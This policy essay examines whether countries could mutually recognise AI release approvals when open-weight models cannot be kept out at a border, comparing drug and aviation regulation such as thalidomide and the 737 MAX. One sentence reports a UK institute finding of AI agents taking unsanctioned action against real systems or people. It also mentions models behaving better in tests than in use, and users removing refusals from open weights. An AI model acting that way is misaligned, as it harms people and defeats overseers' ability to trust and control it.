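# Mutual recognition of AI release approvals when published weights cannot be stopped at a border

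## What are import gates, mutual recognition and open-weight release?

Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept each other's inspections, test results or approvals, so that manufacturers do not have to repeat every check in every market. Drug regulators and aviation authorities have had such agreements for decades. Some people now want governments to approve advanced AI models before release. If governments do, mutual recognition will look attractive for the same reason. Whether recognizing foreign approvals makes sense depends on what a country can do when it thinks one was wrong.

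Suppose country A approves a product that country B would have refused. If the product is a pill, B can withhold its own approval, so that pharmacies in B cannot lawfully stock it and customs officers can seize shipments. Travellers will still bring in a few packets, but far fewer than pharmacies would have sold. If it is an airliner, B can refuse to register it and ban it from B's airspace, and smuggling is not a realistic way around those rules. If it is a hosted model (an AI model that stays on its provider's servers and reaches users over a network), B can order the provider to stop serving people in B. Some users will disguise their location, but the provider can still see accounts and close them. Governments have already restricted access in this way. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" US ban in June on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company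 Anthropic. In that case the provider's own government cut foreigners off, but a provider willing to obey B could also cut off users in B.

Suppose instead that the product is a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Once the developer in A has put the file on a public download site, people in B can download it, copy it and pass it on. B can order a website to remove the file, but copies already made will still work.

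A country's import gate is the set of legal and practical means it has to keep out a product that another country has approved. B has one for the pill, the airliner and, imperfectly, the hosted model. It has much less ability to keep out the weights file.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a model open share the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code. The weights are the part that matters for safety, because a user who has them can cheaply retrain the model on new data and remove its built-in refusals. Licence terms do little to prevent this. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's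 licence expressly forbade. They add that the release of such a model cannot be undone.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that some need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Hedlin also notes that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading ones only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A regulator worried about what this year's best hosted model can do may therefore face the same problem in a downloadable model before the end of next year.

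### Inspections, test results and decisions

A release approval is a regulator's permission to make a model available. Few countries require anything like this yet, but the term is useful for asking what one country might accept from another. Suppose country A's regulator has examined and approved a model. Country B could adopt three different parts of that work.

The first is an inspection, in which A's officials visit the developer and report that it guards its weights properly and runs the tests it describes. The second is a test result, such as how many of a set of hacking tasks the model completed under stated conditions. The third is the decision to allow the model's release.

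B can use a sound inspection or test result from A and still refuse approval. Regulators call it reliance when they use another regulator's work as evidence but make their own decision. A test result describes the model, so if it is accurate in A, it is accurate in B. An approval decision also involves judging how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and B may judge differently on identical evidence, perhaps because its hospitals run on older software. Discussions of "recognising" foreign AI safety work often fail to distinguish between using the evidence and accepting the decision. Partnership on AI's *PAI Policy Alignment* (2024), for instance, refers to institutions recognising "each other's functions", which could mean either.

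Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 to test AI systems. In a statement quoted by Out-Law News, the government said the institute would not designate any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

Even test results are not automatically comparable. Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and get different scores because one gave the model more attempts or marked the answers more generously. The British institute (UK AISI) therefore advises evaluators to attend to both the settings under which a model produces its outputs and the criteria for scoring them. People are working on this technical problem, but accepting a foreign decision raises a different sort of problem that better measurement would not remove.

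### Licensing AI like a drug

The idea of a release approval for AI comes mostly from medicine. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, called for an approval system modeled on that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Hinton said that nobody can simply develop a drug and put it on the market. The company must first convince the FDA, at a cost of something like a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least that requirement.

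*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the analogy most carefully. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Linking the tests to the decision gives the regime its force. Because the regulator can refuse approval, it can also dictate how firms run their tests, and a firm with more products on the way has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

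Drug regulation can work like this because a drug is a molecule that stays the same, and regulators know roughly which harms to look for. Liver damage from medicines, for example, has its own measurements and statistics, and trials enrol enough patients for the statistics to be meaningful. Trials are also hard to hide, as is selling an unapproved medicine at scale, since doctors must prescribe it and insurers must agree to pay for it.

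Carpenter and Ezell find that advanced AI lacks most of these properties. Someone can retrain a model or embed it in other software that makes it more capable, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs a new approval, or whether evidence about the original still applies. The businesses that deploy a model are often not the ones that developed it, and they may lack the expertise and access to test it. When weights are openly released, there is also no equivalent of the medical profession between the product and the public.

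Risk is also hard to measure. People can describe some harms from AI but have no basis for giving them a probability, and nobody has imagined some of the others yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

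They say the two greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers have more evidence now than in 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the British institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These cases are evidence of a specific danger, but much weaker evidence than a clinical trial with thousands of patients would provide.

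Carpenter and Ezell object to applying approval regulation "simplistically", but they say outright that they are not claiming it is impossible. They would keep the gradual approach by which drug regulation developed. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones, but not veto new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. For AI, they would likewise learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and reporting duties, while collecting incident reports and improving the tests. They concede that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

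A country that starts with the light version of drug regulation and adds the veto later faces a further difficulty with open-weight models. The 1906 law worked by removing products from sale, and a government loses that power once the weights are public, so the light version would not work for these models.

Carpenter and Ezell also expect harmonised rules to matter far more for AI than for medicines, because harm from AI could spread across borders and laboratories can move to places with laxer rules. They think an approval regime would remain constrained without legal uniformity, at least on minimum requirements. But they worry that under strong uniformity, regulators would learn less from countries trying different rules. Mutual recognition of release approvals would go well beyond a shared minimum, because B would accept A's conclusion about a particular model.

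### Where things stand in late 2026

No international agreement requires any country to recognise another's approval of an AI release. The recent agreements concern tests, standards and sharing information.

The broadest of these is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November together with nine companies. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. On open weights, the developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open development. The declaration contains nothing about accepting one another's release decisions. Britain and Canada, in the Cabinet Office's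 *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), likewise promise to share information about risks and to explore coordinated evaluations. Costa Rica did raise mutual recognition at a United Nations meeting, but only as a future goal, when it proposed building "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification".

Cooperation on testing is fragile. The US government asked American developers not to give Britain's institute their new models before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

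There is also very little to recognise, because hardly any government issues release approvals. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions they found are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Most of these jurisdictions are in B's position, governing models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license. However, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called in September for mandatory testing before release. The United States and China did not sign the call.

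The absence of the United States and China matters a great deal because most of the models come from those two countries. Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US government reviews some advanced models before release under an unpublished and nominally voluntary framework, which reportedly exempts American open-weight models. Webster (2026) thinks, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that China has not decided how to balance openness against control, and meanwhile its companies keep publishing models.

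So in most cases the developer decides whether to publish weights. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a comparable one after minimal evaluation. If governments start approving releases, the same thing could happen between countries.

### Three premises behind the containment argument

Why do countries tolerate each other's mistakes over drugs and aircraft at all? A natural answer is that one regulator's mistake does limited damage elsewhere. B can afford to lean on A's work because, if A turns out to be careless, B has ways to protect itself. This containment argument rests on three premises:

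1. **Exclusion.** B can keep out a product that A has approved.
2. **Locality.** The harm stays where people use the product.
3. **Reversibility.** If the approval proves to be a mistake, someone can undo it.

Doctors and insurers, not just customs officers, do much to keep out an unapproved medicine, because it can't sell in any quantity unless doctors and insurers cooperate. Someone can download a weights file to their own computer without the help of any such intermediary.

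Whether harm stays where a product is used depends on the kind of harm. Harm to users falls on those who use a product or are served with it. A pill that damages the liver harms those who swallow it, and a model that writes insecure code mainly endangers those who run the code. If B keeps either product out, it keeps out most of the harm. Harm through misuse is harm that a user of a model does to others, who may be in another country. A criminal in A can use a model to break into a hospital network in B without the model being available in B. Even a perfect import gate would not stop him, whether the model is hosted or its weights are published, but the provider of a hosted model can notice him and close his account.

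One premise can also make up for a weakness in another. An import gate that lets some products through matters less if A can correct its mistake within a week, and an irreversible mistake by A matters less to B if the product never enters B.

Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approvals are reversible, at least in fact, because a regulator can later demand new warnings or take the drug off the market. Withdrawal cannot undo injuries patients have already suffered, but it prevents more. Europe's voluntary code of practice for AI developers uses the same remedy. As *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises it, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model that fails them. A provider can quickly do all of that to a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model can withhold the weights before release, but afterwards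 it can only take down its own copy.

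## How can a country accept foreign drug inspections and still refuse the drug?

Suppose a factory in Ireland makes tablets for the American market. Irish inspectors visit it, and the FDA normally accepts their report instead of sending its own people. The FDA still decides whether anyone may sell the tablets in the United States. Europe likewise accepts the FDA's inspections of American factories but decides for itself whether to approve American drugs.

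The EU and the United States set rules for accepting each other's inspections in an annex to a trade agreement they concluded in 1998. The version now in force, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), covers good manufacturing practice, the systems a manufacturer uses to make sure that every batch of a medicine has the right identity, strength, quality and purity. Inspectors check whether the factory reliably makes what it is supposed to make. Regulators decide separately whether the medicine does patients more good than harm when they grant or refuse a marketing authorisation, the permission to sell a particular medicine in their territory. The annex does not oblige either side to grant this authorisation.

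### The EU–US agreement, clause by clause

The main obligation, in Article 8, is that each side must accept the inspection documents that the other side's recognised authorities issue for factories in their own territory. The annex defines acceptance narrowly, as relying on "the factual findings in such document". If Irish inspectors report that a factory's cleaning records don't match its batches, the FDA takes that as a fact but decides for itself what to do about it.

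Either side can also decline a particular document. The annex gives examples of acceptable reasons, such as material inconsistencies in the report or quality defects found in medicines already on sale. The side that declines must explain why and may ask the inspectors for clarification. For factories in third countries, such as India or China, acceptance is optional and each side sets its own terms.

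The annex is narrower than the term "mutual recognition" suggests, and mainly covers factories whose products are already on the market. Before approving a drug, one side may ask the other to inspect the factory, and can inspect it itself if the other declines. The annex excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs. It left human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines for a joint committee to consider by July 2022. According to *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*, a European Medicines Agency status page last updated in June 2026, the two sides postponed that decision because of the pandemic and still need to agree a new date. Some caution makes sense, since vaccines go to millions of healthy people and blood products can carry infections.

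Each side checked the other's competence before relying on its inspections. The FDA assessed the authority of each EU member state separately, looking at its legal powers, resources, inspector training and handling of conflicts of interest. Each authority had to provide an audit that the FDA could observe, four inspection reports, and the training files of the inspectors who wrote them. The annex would have lapsed if the Europeans had sent their paperwork on time and the FDA had still not finished by July 2019. The FDA finished, and EMA dates full operation for most human medicines to 11 July 2019. Two of the best-funded regulatory systems in the world had needed 21 years to get from a signed agreement to routine acceptance of each other's factory inspections. Veterinary medicines followed only on 29 May 2026.

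A recognized authority can also lose that status. European authorities must undergo an audit every five or six years, which the FDA may observe. Either side can suspend its recognition of an authority if it gives objective reasons in writing. It then no longer has to accept new documents from that authority, and it can reject earlier ones on health grounds.

Article 18, the safeguard clause, confirms that an importing country may protect health at whatever level "it deems appropriate". It also preserves each side's right to inspect a factory in the other's territory. Such inspections are supposed to be exceptional. The host must get written notice and may send someone along, but it cannot block the inspection.

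Companies that import medicines into the EU must employ a qualified person, an expert who certifies each batch and ordinarily must have it retested. Under the agreement, the qualified person can skip retesting American-made products after verifying that the manufacturer ran the tests in the United States. But each batch still needs a certificate that it complies with the marketing authorisation, so the waiver does not help a drug that the EU has not authorised.

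The EU has similar agreements on inspections and batches with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland, though their scope varies a good deal. The Swiss agreement, for example, covers gene and cell therapies, which the American one excludes. Switzerland and Israel also recognize the EU's official batch releases, in which a government authority clears a batch for use, and the EU recognizes theirs. Israel had to implement the relevant EU legislation and adopt EU inspection procedures before its agreement took effect.

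### Using a foreign approval as evidence

A regulator can go further and use a foreign marketing authorisation as evidence for its own. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has done this since January 2024 under its *International Recognition Procedure*. A company can use the procedure if it already has approval from a listed regulator in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States or the European Economic Area. It submits that regulator's assessment reports, and the MHRA makes a "targeted assessment" instead of starting from scratch. Despite the procedure's name, this is reliance rather than recognition, because the MHRA still makes the decision.

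Under the September 2025 guidance, the fast route takes 60 days and is open to medicines approved within the previous two years. A 110-day route covers approvals up to ten years old and medicines that are harder to judge, such as the first drug of a new class, a drug with only a conditional approval abroad, or one whose main trial had no comparison group. If major objections remain at day 110, the application moves to the ordinary 210-day national timetable.

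The MHRA can reject an application if it finds the evidence "insufficiently robust", which is an easy standard to meet because the agency does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous or that the foreign regulator made a mistake. The supplementary guidance to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* also requires the foreign assessment to be complete, in English and with nothing blacked out except personal information, so British assessors can see how the other regulator reached its view.

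The MHRA accepts a foreign approval only if the foreign regulator did a full review of its own, rather than relying on another regulator's approval. It does not accept emergency approvals. Without the full-review requirement, a careless approval could pass from country to country, and the fifth regulator might mistake one review for four independent ones. Applicants must also disclose whether any other listed regulator has refused, suspended or withdrawn the same product.

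Changes in 2026 were mostly procedural. In July the MHRA added sections on scope and on the initial check of applications, according to the update log of its *International Recognition Procedure* (2026). Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a British centre that supports developers of these therapies, reports that since 13 July applicants have had one chance to respond when the MHRA asks for corrections during this check.

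This is attractive to a country in B's position because the country gets most of the time savings expected from recognition and keeps its full power to refuse.

### How EU countries gave up part of their veto

Inside the EU, a national regulator has much less freedom to refuse a drug. A company with a marketing authorisation in one member state, called the reference state, can ask other states to recognise it. Those states receive the reference state's assessment and have 90 days to approve it. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a state that cannot approve the assessment to object on the ground of a "potential serious risk to public health".

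The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) defines this risk as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. "Serious" covers death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. Because regulators must weigh the risk against the benefit, a state can also object that the company has not properly shown that the drug works, or that the leaflet would mislead patients.

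The European Commission lets the receiving state object to a drug because of specific risks within its own territory, such as an unusual danger to its patients. The state cannot object merely because its own policies or scientific requirements differ, or because it is more cautious than its neighbours. The Commission tells the state that its task is not to decide whether the first authorisation "can be improved on".

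Once a state objects, a coordination group of the member states has 60 days to agree. If the group fails, the reference state refers the dispute to EMA, whose scientific committee gives an opinion. The Commission then makes a decision that binds all the countries involved, and they have 30 days to comply. This decision can require an objecting state to authorise a medicine that its own experts think unsafe.

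But the objector can also win, so a small country that can no longer refuse a drug on its own may still get a larger country's approval overturned. EMA's *Questions & answers on Article 29(4) referral procedures* (2026) explains that the committee appoints one lead assessor for the reference state and another for the objecting side. The company cannot end the dispute by withdrawing its application only from the objecting country; it would have to withdraw everywhere in the European Economic Area. The Commission's decision can require every state involved to refuse the drug or revoke an authorisation it has already granted.

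These rules are about to change. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that replacement legislation appeared on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, with most of it applying from December 2028. The March 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the same ground for objection and the same 30 days to comply, but changed how disputes end. If the coordination group cannot agree, the majority's position goes to the Commission, which may consult the scientific committee but need not. Under that text, a dissenting state could be outvoted without a new scientific review.

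Member states still decide whether their health systems will pay for a medicine. In an emergency, a state can suspend a drug on its own territory until the EU reaches a decision. EU law also lets states ban contraceptives and abortion drugs. But most new medicines have no national approval stage, because the Commission grants one authorisation for the whole EU on EMA's advice.

In its guideline, the Commission expects EU states to recognise one another's authorisations because EU law "fully harmonises" the standards for quality, safety and efficacy. The states also share a scientific committee, a body that can settle disputes, and a court, so a state that loses a dispute loses to an institution in which it takes part. Two countries that sign a treaty on AI releases would have none of this unless they built it. The EU example therefore doesn't prove that countries in general will willingly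 accept each other's decisions.

### From the factory to the patient

Even where a regulator has to approve a drug, the drug passes through many hands before it reaches a patient. A tablet made abroad and sold in the EU, for example, first needs a marketing authorisation. This is the only step at which someone asks whether the drug should be on sale at all. It also gives the regulator somebody to hold responsible, because EU law requires the authorisation's holder to have a legal presence in the EU.

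The next check is on the importer, who needs a licence and can lose it. This check can stop a consignment from a factory that has failed its inspection or that no trusted inspector has visited. The qualified person then certifies the batch, which can stop tablets with the wrong dose or a known contaminant, but batch testing does not protect against a drug that is harmful even when made correctly.

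Pharmacy staff scan a code on each pack of prescription medicine to check that it is genuine, and they turn away customers who have no prescription. Doctors can withhold the drug from patients it is likely to hurt, if someone has identified which patients are at risk.

Recalls deal with faults that everyone missed. The March compromise text from the Council of the EU requires a company that suspects a nonconforming product to correct, withdraw or recall it immediately, and to tell the authorities and distributors. The EU and the United States also run systems to alert each other quickly about defects. A recall can remove all of a drug from warehouses and pharmacies, and much of what patients have at home.

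The blood-pressure medicine valsartan shows how long that can take. In 2018 European and American regulators recalled many versions after learning that an active ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer contained a probable carcinogen. The FDA then blocked imports from the factory. The impurity had probably been present since the manufacturer changed its process in 2012. Every check described above missed it for about six years because nobody was testing for it.

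### Thalidomide

Factory inspections and batch tests would not have revealed the danger of thalidomide, because the tablets contained exactly what the label listed. The drug was a sedative that many women also took for morning sickness. Taken in the early weeks of pregnancy, it could kill the embryo or leave the child with missing or shortened limbs. If the present inspection agreement had existed in 1960, the FDA could have safely accepted a favorable report on the German factory, because it could still have refused the drug. A duty to accept West Germany's permission to sell thalidomide would have removed that power, and many American children could have been harmed.

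The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide without a prescription in October 1957. No national law required a regulator to check its safety first. Licensees soon sold it in dozens of other countries. Estimates of the number of affected babies worldwide usually start at 10,000, about half of them in West Germany. In Britain, where the drug needed a prescription, it affected about 2,000 babies, and roughly half of them died within months. In Canada, it was on the market for only about a year but injured more than 100 children.

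In the United States the licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied for approval in September 1960. At the time, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was insufficient and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. In early 1961 she came across reports of nerve damage in patients. She still had not approved the drug in November, when doctors abroad linked it to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

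The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States. The country had about nine times as many births as Canada, so the Canadian rate would have produced about a thousand American cases. The West German rate would have produced more than 20,000. The comparisons are crude because the drug was on sale for different lengths of time and under different rules, but no plausible adjustment would bring either estimate close to 17.

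In all 17 cases, the drug reached patients without an approval. The FDA traced seven of them to tablets obtained abroad. The other ten came from samples that Richardson-Merrell handed out while it waited for permission. The company gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. It called this clinical research, which the law allowed without the FDA's agreement. Many of the doctors kept no record of who had received the tablets, so the true number of injured children may well be higher. Congress tightened the rules on trials in 1962, in the same law that made companies prove their drugs effective.

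The bigger leak was an exemption in American law, and fairly few tablets crossed the border privately. Both leaks were limited by the supply of tablets, since a doctor could treat the patients in his practice only until his box of samples ran out.

Luck played a part as well. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed embryos, and she delayed it for other reasons. Americans were protected because their regulator decided separately and took longer, so the harm became visible elsewhere first. If the first approval had bound every country, no large country would have remained unexposed by the time doctors recognized the harm.

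Separate decisions can also do harm. Canada left thalidomide on sale for about three months after West Germany withdrew it, and Japanese companies kept selling it even longer. A cautious regulator also keeps out good medicines. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell drew attention to a "drug lag", in which British patients got useful new drugs years before Americans did. People who died waiting for those drugs are much harder to count than children with thalidomide injuries, which is one reason to favor the British approach of borrowing foreign evidence and deciding quickly.

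### Weak regulators and online pharmacies

A country that cannot test a drug can make little use of its legal right to refuse it. In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died of kidney failure after taking syrups imported from India. Tests for the World Health Organization (WHO) found that the syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic industrial chemicals that can get into a syrup when a manufacturer uses contaminated or substituted solvents. Indian officials said their own samples had passed testing. The Gambia's medicines agency had the power to keep the syrups out, but the country had no laboratory that could test them.

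Later that year, dozens of children in Uzbekistan died after taking syrup from a different Indian manufacturer. In Indonesia, syrups made by domestic companies killed about 200 people, so even perfect border controls would not have prevented those deaths. The danger of diethylene glycol was already well known. It had killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, which led the United States to require safety review before drugs could be sold.

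In the Gambia, health workers and Red Cross volunteers went from house to house to collect the remaining bottles. This came too late for the children who had died, but it kept the collected bottles from poisoning anyone else.

Even strong regulators have trouble controlling online pharmacies. A buyer can order from a foreign website without seeing a doctor, and customs officers cannot open every parcel. Some sites send a genuine medicine that the buyer's country has not approved, and others send a fake. Regulators can shut down a site or get a payment company to drop it, but the seller often reappears under another name.

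Still, someone has to manufacture every tablet and send each customer a parcel. A seller who wants to supply a large share of a country's patients has to ship in bulk, which makes the business easier to find. Most patients also have good reason to prefer an ordinary pharmacy, where the pills are probably real.

The premise that a country can keep out a drug it refuses therefore holds quite well where the regulator is competent. Some of the drug may still be smuggled in, but the harm is roughly proportional to the number of tablets that get through. A country like the Gambia in 2022 had the legal power to exclude a drug but largely couldn't do so in practice, so it had to depend on the manufacturer and on Indian regulators. EU members have given up much of their individual power to exclude a drug in return for a share in a common decision.

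Refusing to authorise an antibiotic does not keep out bacteria that have become resistant to it elsewhere. When people in one country overuse the drug, resistant bacteria can evolve there and travel abroad in people who never took it.

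## How can a country accept foreign aircraft certificates and still refuse the aircraft?

An airliner, unlike an imported medicine, may enter a country every day without being sold there. International law treats these visits differently from adding an aircraft to the country's own register. A Lufthansa jet that lands in Chicago remains on the German register, but if an American airline buys a jet of the same model, that jet joins the American register. People often say that countries recognise each other's aircraft certificates without distinguishing between these two cases.

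The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, governs visiting aircraft. Every airliner has a certificate of airworthiness, in which the country of registry certifies that the individual aircraft conforms to an approved design and is fit to fly. Article 33 requires other member countries to recognise the certificate if the country of registry issued it under requirements at least as strict as the treaty's minimum standards.

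An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which is an aviation authority's finding that the design meets its safety rules. Article 33 does not cover type certificates. When an airline wants to register a foreign aircraft model at home, its own authority normally has to approve the design first, which is called validation. The authority can rely heavily on the foreign work, and some countries automatically accept any design that a large foreign authority has certified, but the Convention doesn't require them to.

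The United States once tried to extend its control over aircraft designs to visiting foreign aircraft. On 25 May 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing all 271 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended the DC-10's type certificate on 6 June and also barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace. European authorities developed their own inspection programme, and Britain let its DC-10s fly again on 19 June. Other European countries did much the same, but the United States kept its ban until 13 July.

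European airlines sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, agreed with them in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). The court held that the FAA could reject the European certificates only if the requirements behind them fell below the treaty's minimum, which the FAA had never claimed. The FAA pointed to Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency, but the court read that article as covering places too dangerous for any aircraft to fly over, not doubts about one aircraft model. It also read the treaties as leaving such doubts to each aircraft's country of registry, an approach the FAA had called "considerably risky".

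So a country has a much freer hand in keeping a design off its own register than in turning away a visitor.

### What the second authority may check

Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so the most important validation arrangement is the one the United States and the EU signed in 2008. Article 4 of the *Consolidated Version of the Agreement between the USA and the EU* (2025), published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires each side to accept the other's findings and approvals, but only on the terms set out in the annexes. The airworthiness annex requires each authority to validate the other's aircraft designs and issue its own certificate.

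FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* gives the details. Minor design changes, repair designs and many parts get acceptance, which means the first authority's approval counts as the second's and no application is needed. Somewhat bigger matters get streamlined validation, in which the second authority issues its own certificate without a technical review. For a type certificate, it has 20 working days to finish the paperwork. The agreement caps its effort at eight working hours.

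No new aircraft design qualifies for the streamlined route. The only type certificates that can qualify are those for piston engines and propellers, and they don't if they need something like a new exemption from the rules. A new airliner goes through technical validation, in which engineers from the second authority look at the design itself.

The second authority's review is limited to a quarter of the work it would have done to certify the aircraft from scratch. It lists the areas it wants to examine in a work plan, and each must meet an agreed criterion, such as new technology, a novel use of existing technology, or an item on its published list of safety concerns. If it strays outside the criteria, the first authority is supposed to object. The first authority checks everything not on the plan on the second's behalf, using the second's rules, so FAA engineers decide whether most of a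 new Boeing meets European requirements.

The European engineers need a justification and their management's approval to read an individual test report. Under the procedures, the usual justifications are that the issue is new to them and calls for judgement, or that an aircraft with similar features has had an accident. They can fly the aircraft to get to know it and catch late problems, but not to repeat the first authority's tests.

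If the two authorities disagree about what a rule means, the interpretation of the authority whose rule it is prevails. Other disputes go from the project managers through several layers of management to a joint board, and then to a second board, where each side has one vote and decisions need consensus. Unlike the EU's rules on medicines, the agreement provides for no binding decision. If talks fail, either side can stop accepting the disputed findings after giving 30 days' notice, but approvals it has already issued stay valid.

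Neither side has to wait that long in an emergency. Under Article 15, each side can still choose its own level of protection and take immediate safety measures, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. Japan's agreement with the European Union (2020) has a similar clause that allows immediate action when there is a reasonable risk to safety.

The authorities keep widening what they accept. The current procedures are Revision 7, as amended on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page. In that amendment, the FAA and EASA relaxed the paperwork for exported parts and simplified European approval of some modifications on small used aircraft from America. *Wrap-up Session* (Aron and Locke, 2025) reports that officials from the United States, the EU, Canada and Brazil discussed a "roadmap to acceptance of each other's certificates" at a conference the same week.

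This year's moves are in the same direction. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports a June agreement to work on common approval routes for new kinds of aviation technology, and AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026) describes a European effort to bring helicopter certification closer to the FAA's. These are mostly plans. The amendment is already in force, but it covers parts and modifications, not the validation of new airliners.

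### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, as a new version of a design from the 1960s. EASA validated it on 27 March.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

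On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it let the aircraft keep flying. The following month an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Every other authority could have grounded the MAX, but none had done so by 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

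On 11 March, China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the MAX. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU also stopped MAX flights, while the FAA's acting head said that its review had found no basis for a grounding. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft and knew most about it, grounded it a few hours later and was among the last authorities to do so.

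On 12 March, EASA grounded the MAXs on European registers, which was plainly within its powers. In a second order that day, it barred foreign airlines from flying MAXs into, within or out of the EU, even though many of those aircraft still had valid certificates at home. That order would have been hard to defend under the American court's reading of Article 33 in the DC-10 case. The question became much less urgent a day later, when the FAA also grounded the MAX.

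The authorities also made separate decisions about when to let the MAX return:

| Authority | Stopped flights | Allowed return | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New software that compares two sensors, changes to wiring, simulator training for pilots |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | American changes, plus a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning, and Canada's own training requirements |
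| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | American changes, plus a similar procedure for false stall warnings and a temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Required changes and training after a test flight in China; Chinese airlines resumed passenger service in January 2023 |

Brazil accepted the American terms within a week, but EASA refused them. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that EASA would approve the design changes itself instead of delegating the work to the FAA, and that it would review more of the flight controls than Boeing was changing. EASA's pilots also flew the modified aircraft before the agency decided.

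The import gate let any authority stop the MAX without American permission and keep it grounded until satisfied, but authorities used it only after 346 people had died. All of them were on Indonesian and Ethiopian airliners, whose national authorities had relied on the American certification. Airlines had 387 MAXs by then. American carriers flew 72 of them and had no fatal crash, and only about eight of the dead were American. Most of the harm fell on passengers in countries that had trusted the American regulator, contrary to the common view that a careless regulator mainly endangers its own citizens.

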